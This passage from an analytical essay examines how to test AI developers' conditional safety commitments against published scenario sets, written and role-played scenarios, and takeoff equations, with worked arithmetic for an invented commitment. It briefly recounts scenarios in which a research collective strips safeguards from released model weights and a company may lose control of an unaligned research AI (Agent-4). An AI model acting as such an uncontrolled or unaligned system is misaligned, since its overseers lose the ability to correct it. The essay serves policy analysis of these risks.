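2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations

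The team then compared each outcome with every other and eliminated the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which in principle allows 15,625 combinations. It kept many of the earlier themes rather than starting again from all of those combinations, and added one new scenario to balance the risks with more opportunities.

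To cover a wide range of futures, the Centre for Future Generations treated each of its nine uncertainties as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The researchers narrowed these down mostly by judgement. They first looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together, rather than reading through every combination. Nine questions form 36 pairs, each of which can be answered in four ways, so checking every pair takes 144 judgements. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. The four exclusions that the researchers describe would together leave 210. They then grouped what remained into about ten storylines, according to which futures they thought policymakers most needed to consider.

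Errors matter when exclusions are this powerful. The researchers say they kept futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models, which are AI models that anyone can download and modify. Yet the pair they list as discarded, powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails, is the one they meant to keep. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because one of their finished scenarios is about that kind of misuse. Readers can spot it only because the researchers published their definitions and exclusions, which is a good reason for every tester to do the same.

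The reasons for discarding a combination also differ in strength. Inconsistency is the safest reason, since a developer cannot, for example, be a year ahead of all its competitors while one of them is only six months behind. Implausibility is a much weaker reason, especially in a field where forecasts vary so widely. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in 1962 of "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Whether a combination is irrelevant depends on the decision at hand. The Centre for Future Generations set aside the combination of no automated AI research and no reliable method of aligning very capable AI, reasoning that alignment would be less urgent in such a future. Taken literally, that would exclude a future in which conditions stay much as they were in 2025. The researchers nevertheless wrote a scenario in which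 progress plateaus, so they presumably meant only that they did not need to vary alignment there. A tester should keep at least one such future, because it shows what a developer gives up by honouring a promise that isn't needed.

The remaining combinations may differ in ways that do not affect the commitment. For Version A, the tester can merge two futures that have opposite outcomes in US–China relations but the same time available, because the difference does not affect Version A. The Centre for Future Generations applied a similar rule, merging a variation into another scenario if it did not change what policymakers would have to decide. It then wrote its scenarios year by year, and where two began alike, it used the same opening until an event separated them. This is useful for testing commitments because it shows the last moment at which a developer could not have known which scenario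 it was in.

### Four published sets

The sets below answer different questions, and their usefulness for testing a developer's promise varies accordingly.

| Set | Purpose | Method | Number of scenarios | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | To help policymakers test policies against different futures | A grid of nine yes-or-no questions, then grouping and feedback from 20 experts | Five, with two endings each | The researchers considered it and left it out |
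| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues), February 2026 | To show governments how capable AI might be in 2030 | Literature, expert interviews and extrapolated trends | Four, with eight variants | No probabilities, though the paper reports what experts expect |
| RAND (Pavel and colleagues), July 2025 | To broaden thinking about AGI and world power | Two axes, revised after 26 interviews | Eight | The researchers chose high impact over high probability |
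| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Barnett and Scher), May 2025 | To organise about 400 research questions | Four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI | Four | Ratings of the harms within each scenario |

The OECD's scenarios are called "Progress stalls", "Progress slows", "Progress continues" and "Progress accelerates". In "Progress stalls", AI systems in 2030 can do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, but not reliably. In "Progress continues", they can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month, and in "Progress accelerates" they match or surpass people at cognitive work. These descriptions are detailed enough to judge whether a model is likely to have crossed a given threshold by 2030, but too coarse to test a deadline. Two versions of "Progress accelerates" could reach the same capabilities in 2030 even though one crossed the threshold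 in 2027 and the other in 2029, a difference of two years in the time the developer has.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, but they report that the experts they consulted generally expected something like "Progress slows" or "Progress continues", with low confidence. Including this seems fairer to readers than omitting it, provided they don't take it as a reason to plan only for the middle two scenarios.

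The OECD set also shows how quickly scenarios go out of date. It uses information up to October 2025, and in its first scenario progress halts after 2025 and capabilities stay largely unchanged. According to Bengio and colleagues, the longest software tasks that models could complete half the time in 2025 were about two and a half hours long. By February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, METR's figure was 12 hours. Progress may still stall, but a tester writing that scenario now would have to start it later and from a higher level of capability. A set of scenarios therefore needs a date, just as a test of a developer's policy needs to specify the policy's version.

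RAND's eight scenarios are coarser still for this purpose. They describe whether AGI strengthens the United States, its adversaries or neither, or whether something halts its development. In "The New '90s", for instance, centralised development leaves the United States dominant, while in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" a war stops AGI development. A company's testing schedule would make little difference to events on this scale. A tester who added dates could still use the contrast between one leader and several close competitors as background for testing an exception for rivals.

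Barnett and Scher present four scenarios that are closer to strategies. They openly favour one, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide and eventually use them, and they consider the risk in the other three unacceptable. In one of those, the US government races to build advanced AI itself, and in another, threats of sabotage keep progress slow. A company's voluntary promise would matter much less in the favoured scenario and these two, because governments would control the pace or strongly influence it. In the fourth, "Light-Touch", private companies race under little regulation, much as they do today. The promise has to work there without government help, so a tester should develop this scenario, although it has no timetable. Barnett and Scher's table rating each scenario's risks of misuse, war and loss of control reflects their own analysis, so a reader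 who doubts their view of the default outcome has reason to doubt the ratings too.

The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* are the best starting point of the four sets because they contain dated events. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", an imaginary company, OmniAI, produces a model in late 2027 that is comparable to one a competitor completed four months earlier. Worried about misuse, OmniAI withholds the software that would turn the model into a reliable agent and builds in protections against harmful modification, but it releases the weights. By December a research collective has removed the protections without making the model less capable. Uncensored copies spread, a wave of automated hacking follows, and nobody can recall the weights.

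A tester could use this story to examine a promise to release model weights only if determined users could not remove the safeguards. The tester would need to add the date the model crossed the threshold, the date OmniAI found out, and the kind of attack its tests covered. This disaster belongs to the "Plateau" scenario, in which progress is slower than in any of the other four. Testing promises only against faster takeoffs would miss failures like this one, where the company has time to act but its safeguard doesn't hold.

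A forecast can also serve as a test scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe their goal in *AI 2027* as "predictive accuracy", and they made the story as concrete and quantitative as they could. That detail is useful to a tester, who can use the sequence of events without accepting that it is likely. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later, so even they thought it more likely than not that AGI would take longer than in their story. The story has two endings, a slowdown and a race. A tester would have to stop before it divides and work out from the commitment what the developer would do next.

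### An invented set for Version A

The invented example needs a smaller set, with times that a reader can check by hand. The grid has four uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Values |
|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 1, 4 or 12 |
| Where progress levels off | Below the threshold, or beyond the harm level |
| Developers near the front | One, or several |
| Pace of safety and security work | Unchanged, or faster with AI's help |

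This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The example assumes that only models beyond the threshold can raise the speed to 4 or 12. Those two speeds therefore cannot occur if progress levels off below the threshold, which rules out 8 combinations and leaves 16.

In 4 of the 16 scenarios, no model crosses the threshold. These differ in the number of developers and the pace of safety work, but the promise never comes into force in any of them, so they can merge into one. The other 12 form 6 pairs that differ only in the number of developers. Version A has no exception for rivals, so that number doesn't affect its dates, and each pair can also merge into one. Half of the resulting 6 scenarios have faster security work. Leaving them out simplifies the arithmetic by keeping the security work at 6 months throughout, but it removes a real possibility. Four scenarios remain, including the one in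 which no model crosses the threshold.

Harm becomes possible 2 years of 2025-pace progress beyond the threshold. Dividing those 24 months by the takeoff speed gives the time available.

| Invented scenario | Takeoff speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | No model reaches the threshold | No deadline, because the harm never becomes possible |
| Slow | 1 | 24 months |
| Medium | 4 | 6 months |
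| Fast | 12 | 2 months |

The fast scenario might begin with a model crossing the threshold on 1 January. By the end of January, developers have made as much progress as in all of 2025. By the end of February they have made twice that much, and a model somewhere is capable of the harm. Reaching that point takes until the end of June in the medium scenario and until the end of the following year in the slow one. The scenarios leave out the developer's tests and security work, because those have to come from the commitment being tested.

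The three speeds were chosen to give a developer that may need 9 months to act very different amounts of time: 24, 6 and 2 months. They are not estimates, and a crossing is not shown to be likely by happening in three of the four scenarios. None of the scenarios covers a speed of about 2, which would give the developer 12 months. That would be the speed in late 2026 if METR's estimate for Anthropic applied to AI progress as a whole. The scenarios also don't cover speeds above 24, which a developer would reach if it made the whole two years of progress in less than a month, in the kind of jump that the Centre for Future Generations left out.

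The record of omissions should include both of these, along with the assumption that the speed stays constant after the threshold. It should also include the case in which progress levels off between the threshold and the harm level, and the possibility that AI shortens the security work. Rivals and secrecy were left out only because Version A doesn't depend on them. If the developer added an exception for competitors with weaker protections, the tester would have to put both back into the grid and count again.

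## Testing a commitment by writing out or acting out a scenario

A tester who has a precisely worded commitment and a set of scenarios can follow the developer through one scenario at a time, noting where the commitment works, where it takes effect too late, and where its wording leaves unclear what the developer must do. One person can do this on paper. A group can also act the scenario out, with different people playing the developer, its rivals and the governments involved. This takes longer, but the group is less likely to forget that rivals have their own plans.

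### Moving through a scenario date by date

The tester first fixes everything the developer doesn't control, including the date on which a model crosses the threshold, the takeoff speed and the rivals' starting positions. None of this may change once the test begins, because the tester may be tempted to slow progress by a few weeks when a safeguard is nearly ready. The tester then goes through each event in date order, such as a test, a decision, a rival's release or the completion of a safeguard, and works out what the developer knows, what the commitment requires, who has to act, what they lose by acting and what rivals are doing in the meantime.

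What the developer knows is the easiest question to get wrong, because the tester knows the whole scenario while the developer knows only its test results. If the chief executive in the story orders an extra test on a hunch, the story no longer tests the commitment. Who has to act depends on the company's internal procedures. At OpenAI, for example, the tester has to allow time for the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision, and consider that the leadership might reject the recommendation. What the company would lose by complying indicates when it will be tempted to use an exception. A developer that is a year ahead would keep most of its lead after a six-week delay, but one that is six weeks ahead could lose all of it.

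Under the invented Version A, for example, a developer promises to test every 3 months and then spend 6 months installing stronger security. In the medium scenario, the takeoff speed is 4 and harm becomes possible 6 months after a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer tests its best model on 31 December and the model crosses the threshold on 1 January.

On 1 January, the developer has a day-old result showing that its model is below the threshold. Version A requires no action, so the developer gives up nothing by following it. Rivals carry on training.

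At the end of March, the next test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. By then the best model is past it by a full year's progress at the 2025 pace. The chief executive orders the security work, which takes up engineers' time and makes it harder for researchers to access the weights. Version A doesn't require the developer to stop training, so the developer keeps improving its models, as do its rivals.

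At the end of June, a model becomes capable of the harm. The security work is half finished, and Version A requires the developer only to continue it.

The security is ready at the end of September, three months late. By then the best model is a year of progress past the harm level, and all summer a thief would have faced only the old security. An auditor checking on any of these dates would have found no breach of the developer's promise.

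The slow scenario has the same starting date, so the security is again ready at the end of September, 15 months before harm becomes possible. In the fast scenario, harm becomes possible at the end of February, a month before the test that would reveal the crossing. Version A therefore succeeds in the slow scenario and fails in the other two. It could just succeed in the medium scenario if the tests were luckily timed, but that should still count as a failure because the safeguard would depend on luck.

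### How much earlier the threshold would have to be

One remedy is to set the threshold at a lower capability, so that the work starts sooner. The tester can calculate how much lower. Let *s* be the takeoff speed, *d* the interval between tests and *m* the installation time, both in years, and let *G* be the gap between the threshold and the harm level, in years of progress at the 2025 pace. The longest delay is *d* + *m*, and during that time developers make *s*(*d* + *m*) years of progress. The safeguard is ready in time only if this is no more than the distance from the threshold to the harm level. Moving the threshold back by *B* years of progress increases that distance to *G* + *B*. Setting the two equal gives the smallest sufficient change:

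G + B = s(d + m)

B = s(d + m) − G

For Version A, *d* is 0.25, *m* is 0.5 and *G* is 2. A negative result counts as 0, because the threshold is already early enough.

| Invented scenario | Progress during the longest delay | Gap | How much earlier the threshold must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (speed 1) | 0.75 years | 2 years | 0 |
| Medium (speed 4) | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year of progress |
| Fast (speed 12) | 9 years | 2 years | 7 years of progress |

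A developer might manage to move the threshold one year earlier, but moving it seven years earlier would turn a conditional commitment into a promise to install the security now. If a model were going to cross the original threshold in 2027, the new threshold would correspond roughly to the models of 2020 or earlier, and all the developer's current models would already be past it. Promising to install the security now may be right, but people who doubt that the dangerous capability will ever arrive would no longer have a reason to support the commitment.

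The formula assumes a constant speed from the new threshold to the harm level, but the invented scenarios assume that only models beyond the original threshold can raise the speed to 4 or 12. If that remains true after the threshold moves, progress between the new threshold and the old one still runs at a speed of 1, so each month of progress takes a full month. Version A is at most 3 months late in the medium scenario and 7 months late in the fast one, so moving the threshold back by 3 or 7 months of progress would be enough.

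If the speed rises gradually from 1 to 12 before models reach the original threshold, and then stays at 12, the answer for the fast scenario is between seven months and seven years. So the developer needs to know both when progress starts to accelerate and how fast it becomes. It would also have to measure how far a model is from the threshold, which Anthropic found it could not do with confidence when it tried to keep its own buffer.

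Testing more often would help, but not enough for the fast scenario. With continuous testing, *d* is 0, and Version A would finish exactly on time in the medium scenario. In the fast scenario, installation alone takes 6 months and only 2 are available, so the threshold would still have to be four years of progress earlier.

### Scenario scrutiny

This arithmetic shows when a promise would take too long to carry out, but not whether the chief executive would order the work or how a rival would react to hearing about it. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, proposed examining such questions through "scenario scrutiny". *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* claims that many proposals for dealing with advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. Scenario scrutiny means taking one plan and repeatedly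 asking what happens next, whereas scenario planning means exploring a range of futures and preparing for each.

The essay describes six weaknesses that this can expose, with a deliberately simple example of each. Two of them are forms of vagueness. A call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may have little behind it except the appeal of the words, which the group calls "applause lights". A plan to beat China in a race to AGI leaves out what happens after victory. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with perhaps a year's lead. It could attack China's AI projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Safety commitments can also stop too early. For example, a promise to pause leaves open what the developer will do during the pause and what would allow it to resume.

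Other proposals depend on mistaken beliefs about how the world will respond. Retraining displaced workers seems sensible by analogy with earlier automation, but in a scenario where AI can do all knowledge work, they may move into jobs that AI and robots soon take over too. An international safety agreement may rest on the optimistic assumption that countries that were recently racing will not look for ways to cheat. To catch such assumptions, the group suggests asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. A reader commenting on the essay objected that political leaders often act from ego or on a whim. The essay partly allows for this by accepting that people may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but it asks scenario writers to give a reason whenever an actor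 passes up an obvious advantage.

The group found an inconsistency in its draft. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could program better than any human, but then realized that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop the technology. This also changed what the group thought governments should do now.

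In the last example, the group tests a law making developers liable for harm against the scenario in *AI 2027*. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the system is aligned. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but shutting the system down would mean giving up its lead. The law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve this choice, which is the main problem.

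A tester can put real commitments into the same situation. Safeguards that a developer promises only for public release would not apply, because OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally. Anthropic's current pledge to delay would probably not apply either. It would be hard to claim a significant lead with a competitor two months behind, and the pledge's alternative condition requires strong evidence that every close competitor has contained catastrophic risk. Amodei's 14-day wait would apply if Agent-4 advanced the frontier, and would use up about a quarter of the two-month lead. Anthropic might still choose to pause for longer, but the tester would have to record that as the company's choice, not a requirement of its policy.

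Liability is perhaps an unfair example, since its supporters may be worried about misuse and would then write a different scenario. The essay acknowledges this and says it is useful to argue about which future is more plausible. For modest policies, it suggests imagining a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how much the writer had to distort their default picture of the future to produce it. It also acknowledges that one plausible success story does not make a plan good. Such a story can still be required of every plan, just as someone awarding a building contract can require a blueprint and cost estimates from every bidder without promising to accept any bid that includes them.

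Readers of a written scenario also can't easily tell which events the author is confident about, or which could change without affecting the conclusion, so they may end up arguing about a trivial detail. The AI Futures Project recommends adding notes and supplements. In a test of a commitment, it also helps to label each date as coming from the scenario, the wording of the commitment, or the tester's guess about how people would behave, because most of the useful disagreement will be about the guesses.

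### The method applied to Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario of its own recommendations. Its *Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes fully transparent, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The story compares this with four alternatives, including one in which the United States races ahead without slowing down. The group recommends that governments adopt the deal but doesn't expect them to. It offers the later events as predictions of what would follow if they did.

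According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that serves their interests. The scenario therefore provides little evidence about whether the United States would adopt the plan, but more about whether China could defeat it.

The treatment of computer chips is the best example. Each government needs to know where the other's AI chips are. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help inspectors trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It then assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the group calculates that this secret project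 would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its aims before then. Like the test of Version A, this calculation compares the time before harm becomes possible with the time the safeguard needs. Someone who thinks inspectors would miss 5 percent of the chips can work out a new deadline without rejecting the whole scenario.

Writing the events in order also revealed a weakness in the plan to the people who wrote it. In an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, said that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, which he called a possible regret. He now thinks serious regulation at home should come first, because it is easier to achieve than the deal and would make the deal more likely.

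Kokotajlo also said that the scenario assumes the government does what his group recommends. A test of a developer's commitment likewise needs to start by assuming the developer keeps it, to find out whether the promise would work. The tester should then run the same scenario again and let the developer follow its incentives, using every exception and delay that the wording allows. If Version A required the chief executive to order the work "promptly", in the second run he or she might spend a month in meetings between the test and the order because the company was about to release a product. A promise that fails the first run needs different numbers, while one that fails only the second needs tighter wording or someone else to make the decision.

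### Acting the scenario out

In a tabletop exercise, people play the actors in a scenario and decide what to do as it unfolds. The AI Futures Project runs one and values it partly because each player follows the incentives of a role, so no single writer has to keep track of everyone's interests. *Plan A* also draws on these exercises. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), based on 30 early sessions of another game, suggests that role-play can identify critical decision points and reveal gaps in research.

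That game became Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play as states and two as technology companies. Each turn, every team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides up its AI research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's budget and diplomatic, military and cyber power. Research moves along a chart of possible technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

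In most games, the companies raced each other. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A team playing Microsoft, for example, signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the necessary safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams that left negotiations until the end usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states, and when they did sign a hasty agreement, someone often broke it. Players who had taken strong action on safety in the first turns sometimes moved on to other goals.

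These findings suggest additions to a written test. If theft is common, a tester should ask what happens when a rival obtains the model on the day it crosses the threshold, because the developer's safeguards would no longer control every copy. If attention fades, the tester should check whether the people responsible for a promise would still have the staff and budget to keep it two years later. Negotiating is difficult late in the game, which is a reason to decide in advance what evidence would justify an exception.

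It is unclear how much the games reveal about real companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments took the initiative, so it is not very surprising that governments usually fell behind. The rules also encourage secrecy, and the companies are competing to win. The three facilitators helped to create the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the study. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory, although a colleague who had not run any games led the structured discussion of their findings. Participants came mostly through word of mouth and were unusually interested in AI risk. But at least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance, so the players' choices may be better informed than those of a random group.

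Four of the 43 games were for AI companies, but the findings cover all the games together. The rules concern the strategy of companies and states in general, not the wording of any developer's policy.

A game built to test a commitment would need different rules. The facilitator would know the scenario's dates but give the developer's team only the results that its promised tests would have produced. Separate players could take the parts of the chief executive, the safety officer and the board, because a single player would not have to persuade anyone. The game would reveal nothing new about the timing in Version A, where the chief executive acts at once and no exceptions apply. It would be much more useful for testing OpenAI's exception for rivals. One team could release a risky model with some protections, and the players representing OpenAI would have to argue over whether those protections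 were similar enough to their own. If several groups played the same situation and reached different answers, that would suggest the exception is too vague to predict how OpenAI would apply it.

Officials can also discuss scenarios without playing roles. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a one-day workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry considered what governments should do in different versions of 2030. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations of AI capability (five levels), human control (two levels) and number of leading developers (three options).

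The groups discussing a stall in AI progress still expected great changes in national security, as more people adopted existing systems. The groups discussing an uncontrollable superintelligence expected events to move much faster than officials could make decisions. In the closing session, one participant asked which measurements and milestones to watch and suggested preparing a response to each, which amounts to an if-then commitment for governments.

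The workshop was less suited to testing how long such a response would take. The organisers left out scenarios in which AI had reached roughly human level by 2030, because they thought superintelligence would probably follow soon after. If they are right, a developer would have only that short period to find out that its model had crossed a threshold and finish its safeguards. The discussion started after this period, so participants did not have to work out whether there was enough time. Nor did anyone play a rival who might exploit a proposal. A workshop like this is a good way to collect measures for a commitment, and a written or acted test can then check whether a developer would have time to carry them out.

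### Does the author decide the outcome?

Whoever writes a scenario can make a promise succeed or fail by choosing what people do. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, collects objections to *Plan A*, including that it mixes realistic prediction with aspiration and that "you made it up". A largely sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, places the story halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and predicts that the real world will be harder for people to understand than the one in the story. Acting the scenario out does not remove the problem, because the facilitator still decides which actions succeed.

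The best reply is that someone else can write the same scenario. A tester can publish the scenario's opening, the commitment and the rules, then ask an independent author and an opponent of the commitment to continue from the same date. The two versions should match on everything that follows from the commitment's wording. If the developer finishes its safeguards in June in one version and in October in the other, the commitment is ambiguous. If the dates are the same but the writers disagree about whether the chief executive would use an exception, the tester at least knows that the result depends on that judgement.

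A reader responding to AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, argued that *Plan A* overlooks the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies. The reader cited the government's legal powers and the public's dislike of the companies, and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. An opposing author could keep the story's events up to the 2028 election and then have the government take over the companies. That change might greatly alter the terms of the deal with China but hardly affect the estimate of how many chips inspectors could find.

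Few people have a reason to test a commitment this way. The AI Futures Project observes that scrutinising one's own policy may reveal uncomfortable problems, while scrutinising a rival's takes a lot of effort for little rhetorical gain. A developer that wants a serious test could pay a critic to write the scenario and agree in advance to publish it. Critics can also test a commitment without permission if it is public and specific enough. Authors who disagree about a policy may still share assumptions, especially if they belong to the same professional circle, so their agreement on a scenario does not show that it is likely.

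An author can do very little to change the result for Version A. A sympathetic author could make Version A work in the medium scenario by having the developer run an extra test in January and finish the security work in four months. But Version A requires neither, so the author would in effect be proposing a better commitment.

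## Testing a commitment in a simulated takeoff

In a written scenario, the tester chooses the takeoff speed and usually keeps it constant. With a takeoff model, the tester instead calculates the speed from starting conditions, such as how much computing power developers have and how much AI systems help with research, and rules for how these affect one another. The calculation moves forward in short steps. The state of AI on one day determines how much research gets done, and that research determines how much AI improves by the next day. The output is a curve of progress over time, showing when an AI model crosses a threshold and when it reaches the harm level. The tester can then add a rule, such as a ban on using new AI models for research for 60 days, run the calculation again and compare the dates.

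### The simplest takeoff equation

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. A single equation can describe its growth:

dS/dt = k S^(1+f)

Here dS/dt is the rate at which the software improves, k sets the initial pace, and f determines how the doubling time changes. If f is zero, S grows by the same proportion every month, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Each doubling takes 2^(−f) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if f is positive and slower if f is negative. Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

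| Value of f | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | About 17 months |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| −0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, 24 | About 67 months |

At the end of the first six months, S is the same in all three cases. With f at 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation gives infinitely good software after about 20 months. That can't happen, so something the equation omits, such as a shortage of chips, has to limit progress before then. The equation is a guide only to the early part of a takeoff.

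The value of f depends on two opposing effects. Suppose each doubling of S multiplies the amount of research that developers get done by 2^a, because better AI does more of the work, but also makes the next proportional improvement 2^b times harder to find. Then f = a − b.

Researchers disagree about whether f is even positive. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which in this equation means a negative f. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes similar work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. It also quotes METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute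 (the computing power used to train models) as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. That is good evidence that AI helps with research, but it doesn't settle the sign of f. For f to be positive, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, whereas handing routine coding to AI could raise the pace once and then leave it level.

Even this simple equation can change whether a commitment works. Under the invented Version A, a developer tests its best model every 3 months and then takes 6 months to install stronger security, so the security is ready 6 to 9 months after a model crosses the threshold. If software doubles every six months at the 2025 pace, the two years of progress between the threshold and the harm level amount to four doublings. With f at 0.5, those take 15 months if a model crosses the threshold at the start of the run, and Version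 A works. If the model crosses two doublings later, the next four take only 7.7 months, and Version A's chance of success falls to slightly better than even. A developer that had just seen software double in 4.2 months at that point, and expected the same pace to continue, would think it had 17 months.

### How the AI Futures model works

Real models separate factors that the simple equation combines. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms that run on it. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

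The AI Futures Project's model, which the group uses to estimate the effects of policies, divides AI research into three parts. Computing power is needed to train models and run experiments. Coding turns ideas into experiments. Research judgement, which the group calls "research taste", is the ability to choose experiments worth running and learn from the results. If AI takes over the coding while the supply of chips stays the same, researchers soon have more experiments ready than they can run. Better judgement still helps, because they learn more from each experiment. Better models improve both coding and judgement, which leads to better software and then to better models.

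The model outputs dates for several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, is as good as the best people at AI research and can automate all of it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work. The group estimates that getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI would take a year and a half at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a separate model around that estimate.

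These milestones are useful for testing commitments about AI R&D automation. For example, Anthropic's models would probably cross its threshold for automated research around SAR, when they could replace its research staff. Under the alternative measure, doubled progress, they would probably cross it earlier. A commitment about biological weapons is harder to place on the curve, because a model could become dangerous in that field well before it could automate research.

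### What a waiting period would achieve

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for Amodei's proposed waiting period and Anthropic's two voluntary measures. It appeared on 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
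| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic's short wait continues throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate even on the optimistic assumption that a takeoff lasts for six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but they would delay research by a different amount because the developer carries on with its previous model during each wait. The delay depends on how much worse that model is than the new one.

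The simple equation can show how this cost builds up. Suppose that f is 0.5, that improvements do not get any harder to find, and that developers may use only software that is at least 75 days old for research. The part of the equation that represents AI's help then depends on the older software:

dS/dt = k S(t) × S(t − 75 days)^f

With the waiting period, the first doubling comes about three weeks late, the third about two months late and the fifth almost three and a half months late. The delay grows because 75-day-old software falls further behind as progress speeds up. If AI didn't help with research, the rule would cause no delay. A waiting period therefore delays progress most in the fast takeoffs that people fear and very little if progress stalls, which is useful for a commitment made under uncertainty.

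The pretraining estimate is tiny for a related reason. During the six weeks, researchers can keep improving their algorithms and data, then use the improvements when training starts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the result a "software overhang", in which unused progress builds up, may produce a sudden jump when training resumes, and may be stolen in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to any promise to pause training runs while other research continues.

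The group does not claim much precision for these figures, which are medians of wide distributions. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and describes the assumptions behind the 60 to 90 day figures as generous. A real rule would probably cover only major new models. A developer might then release many small improvements, none of which counted as significantly more capable, and use each one immediately. Lifland calls the longer waiting period a good first step but would prefer an even longer one, and thinks Anthropic's 14 days would at least give the company practice.

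### How much the answer depends on the model

Changing a single assumption can shift a model's dates by more than a policy does. In the simple equation, lowering f from 0.5 to 0 delays the end of the fifth doubling by 13 months, from about 17 months to 30. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay SAR by about 2 months.

Even with dates this uncertain, a tester can use the model to estimate how much a waiting period delays a milestone, by running it with and without the wait under the same assumptions. Many errors in the dates affect both runs and partly cancel. Some error remains because the assumptions that bring a milestone forward may also change how much a wait delays it. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison under each set of assumptions that people seriously defend, instead of taking the delay from one set and the date from another.

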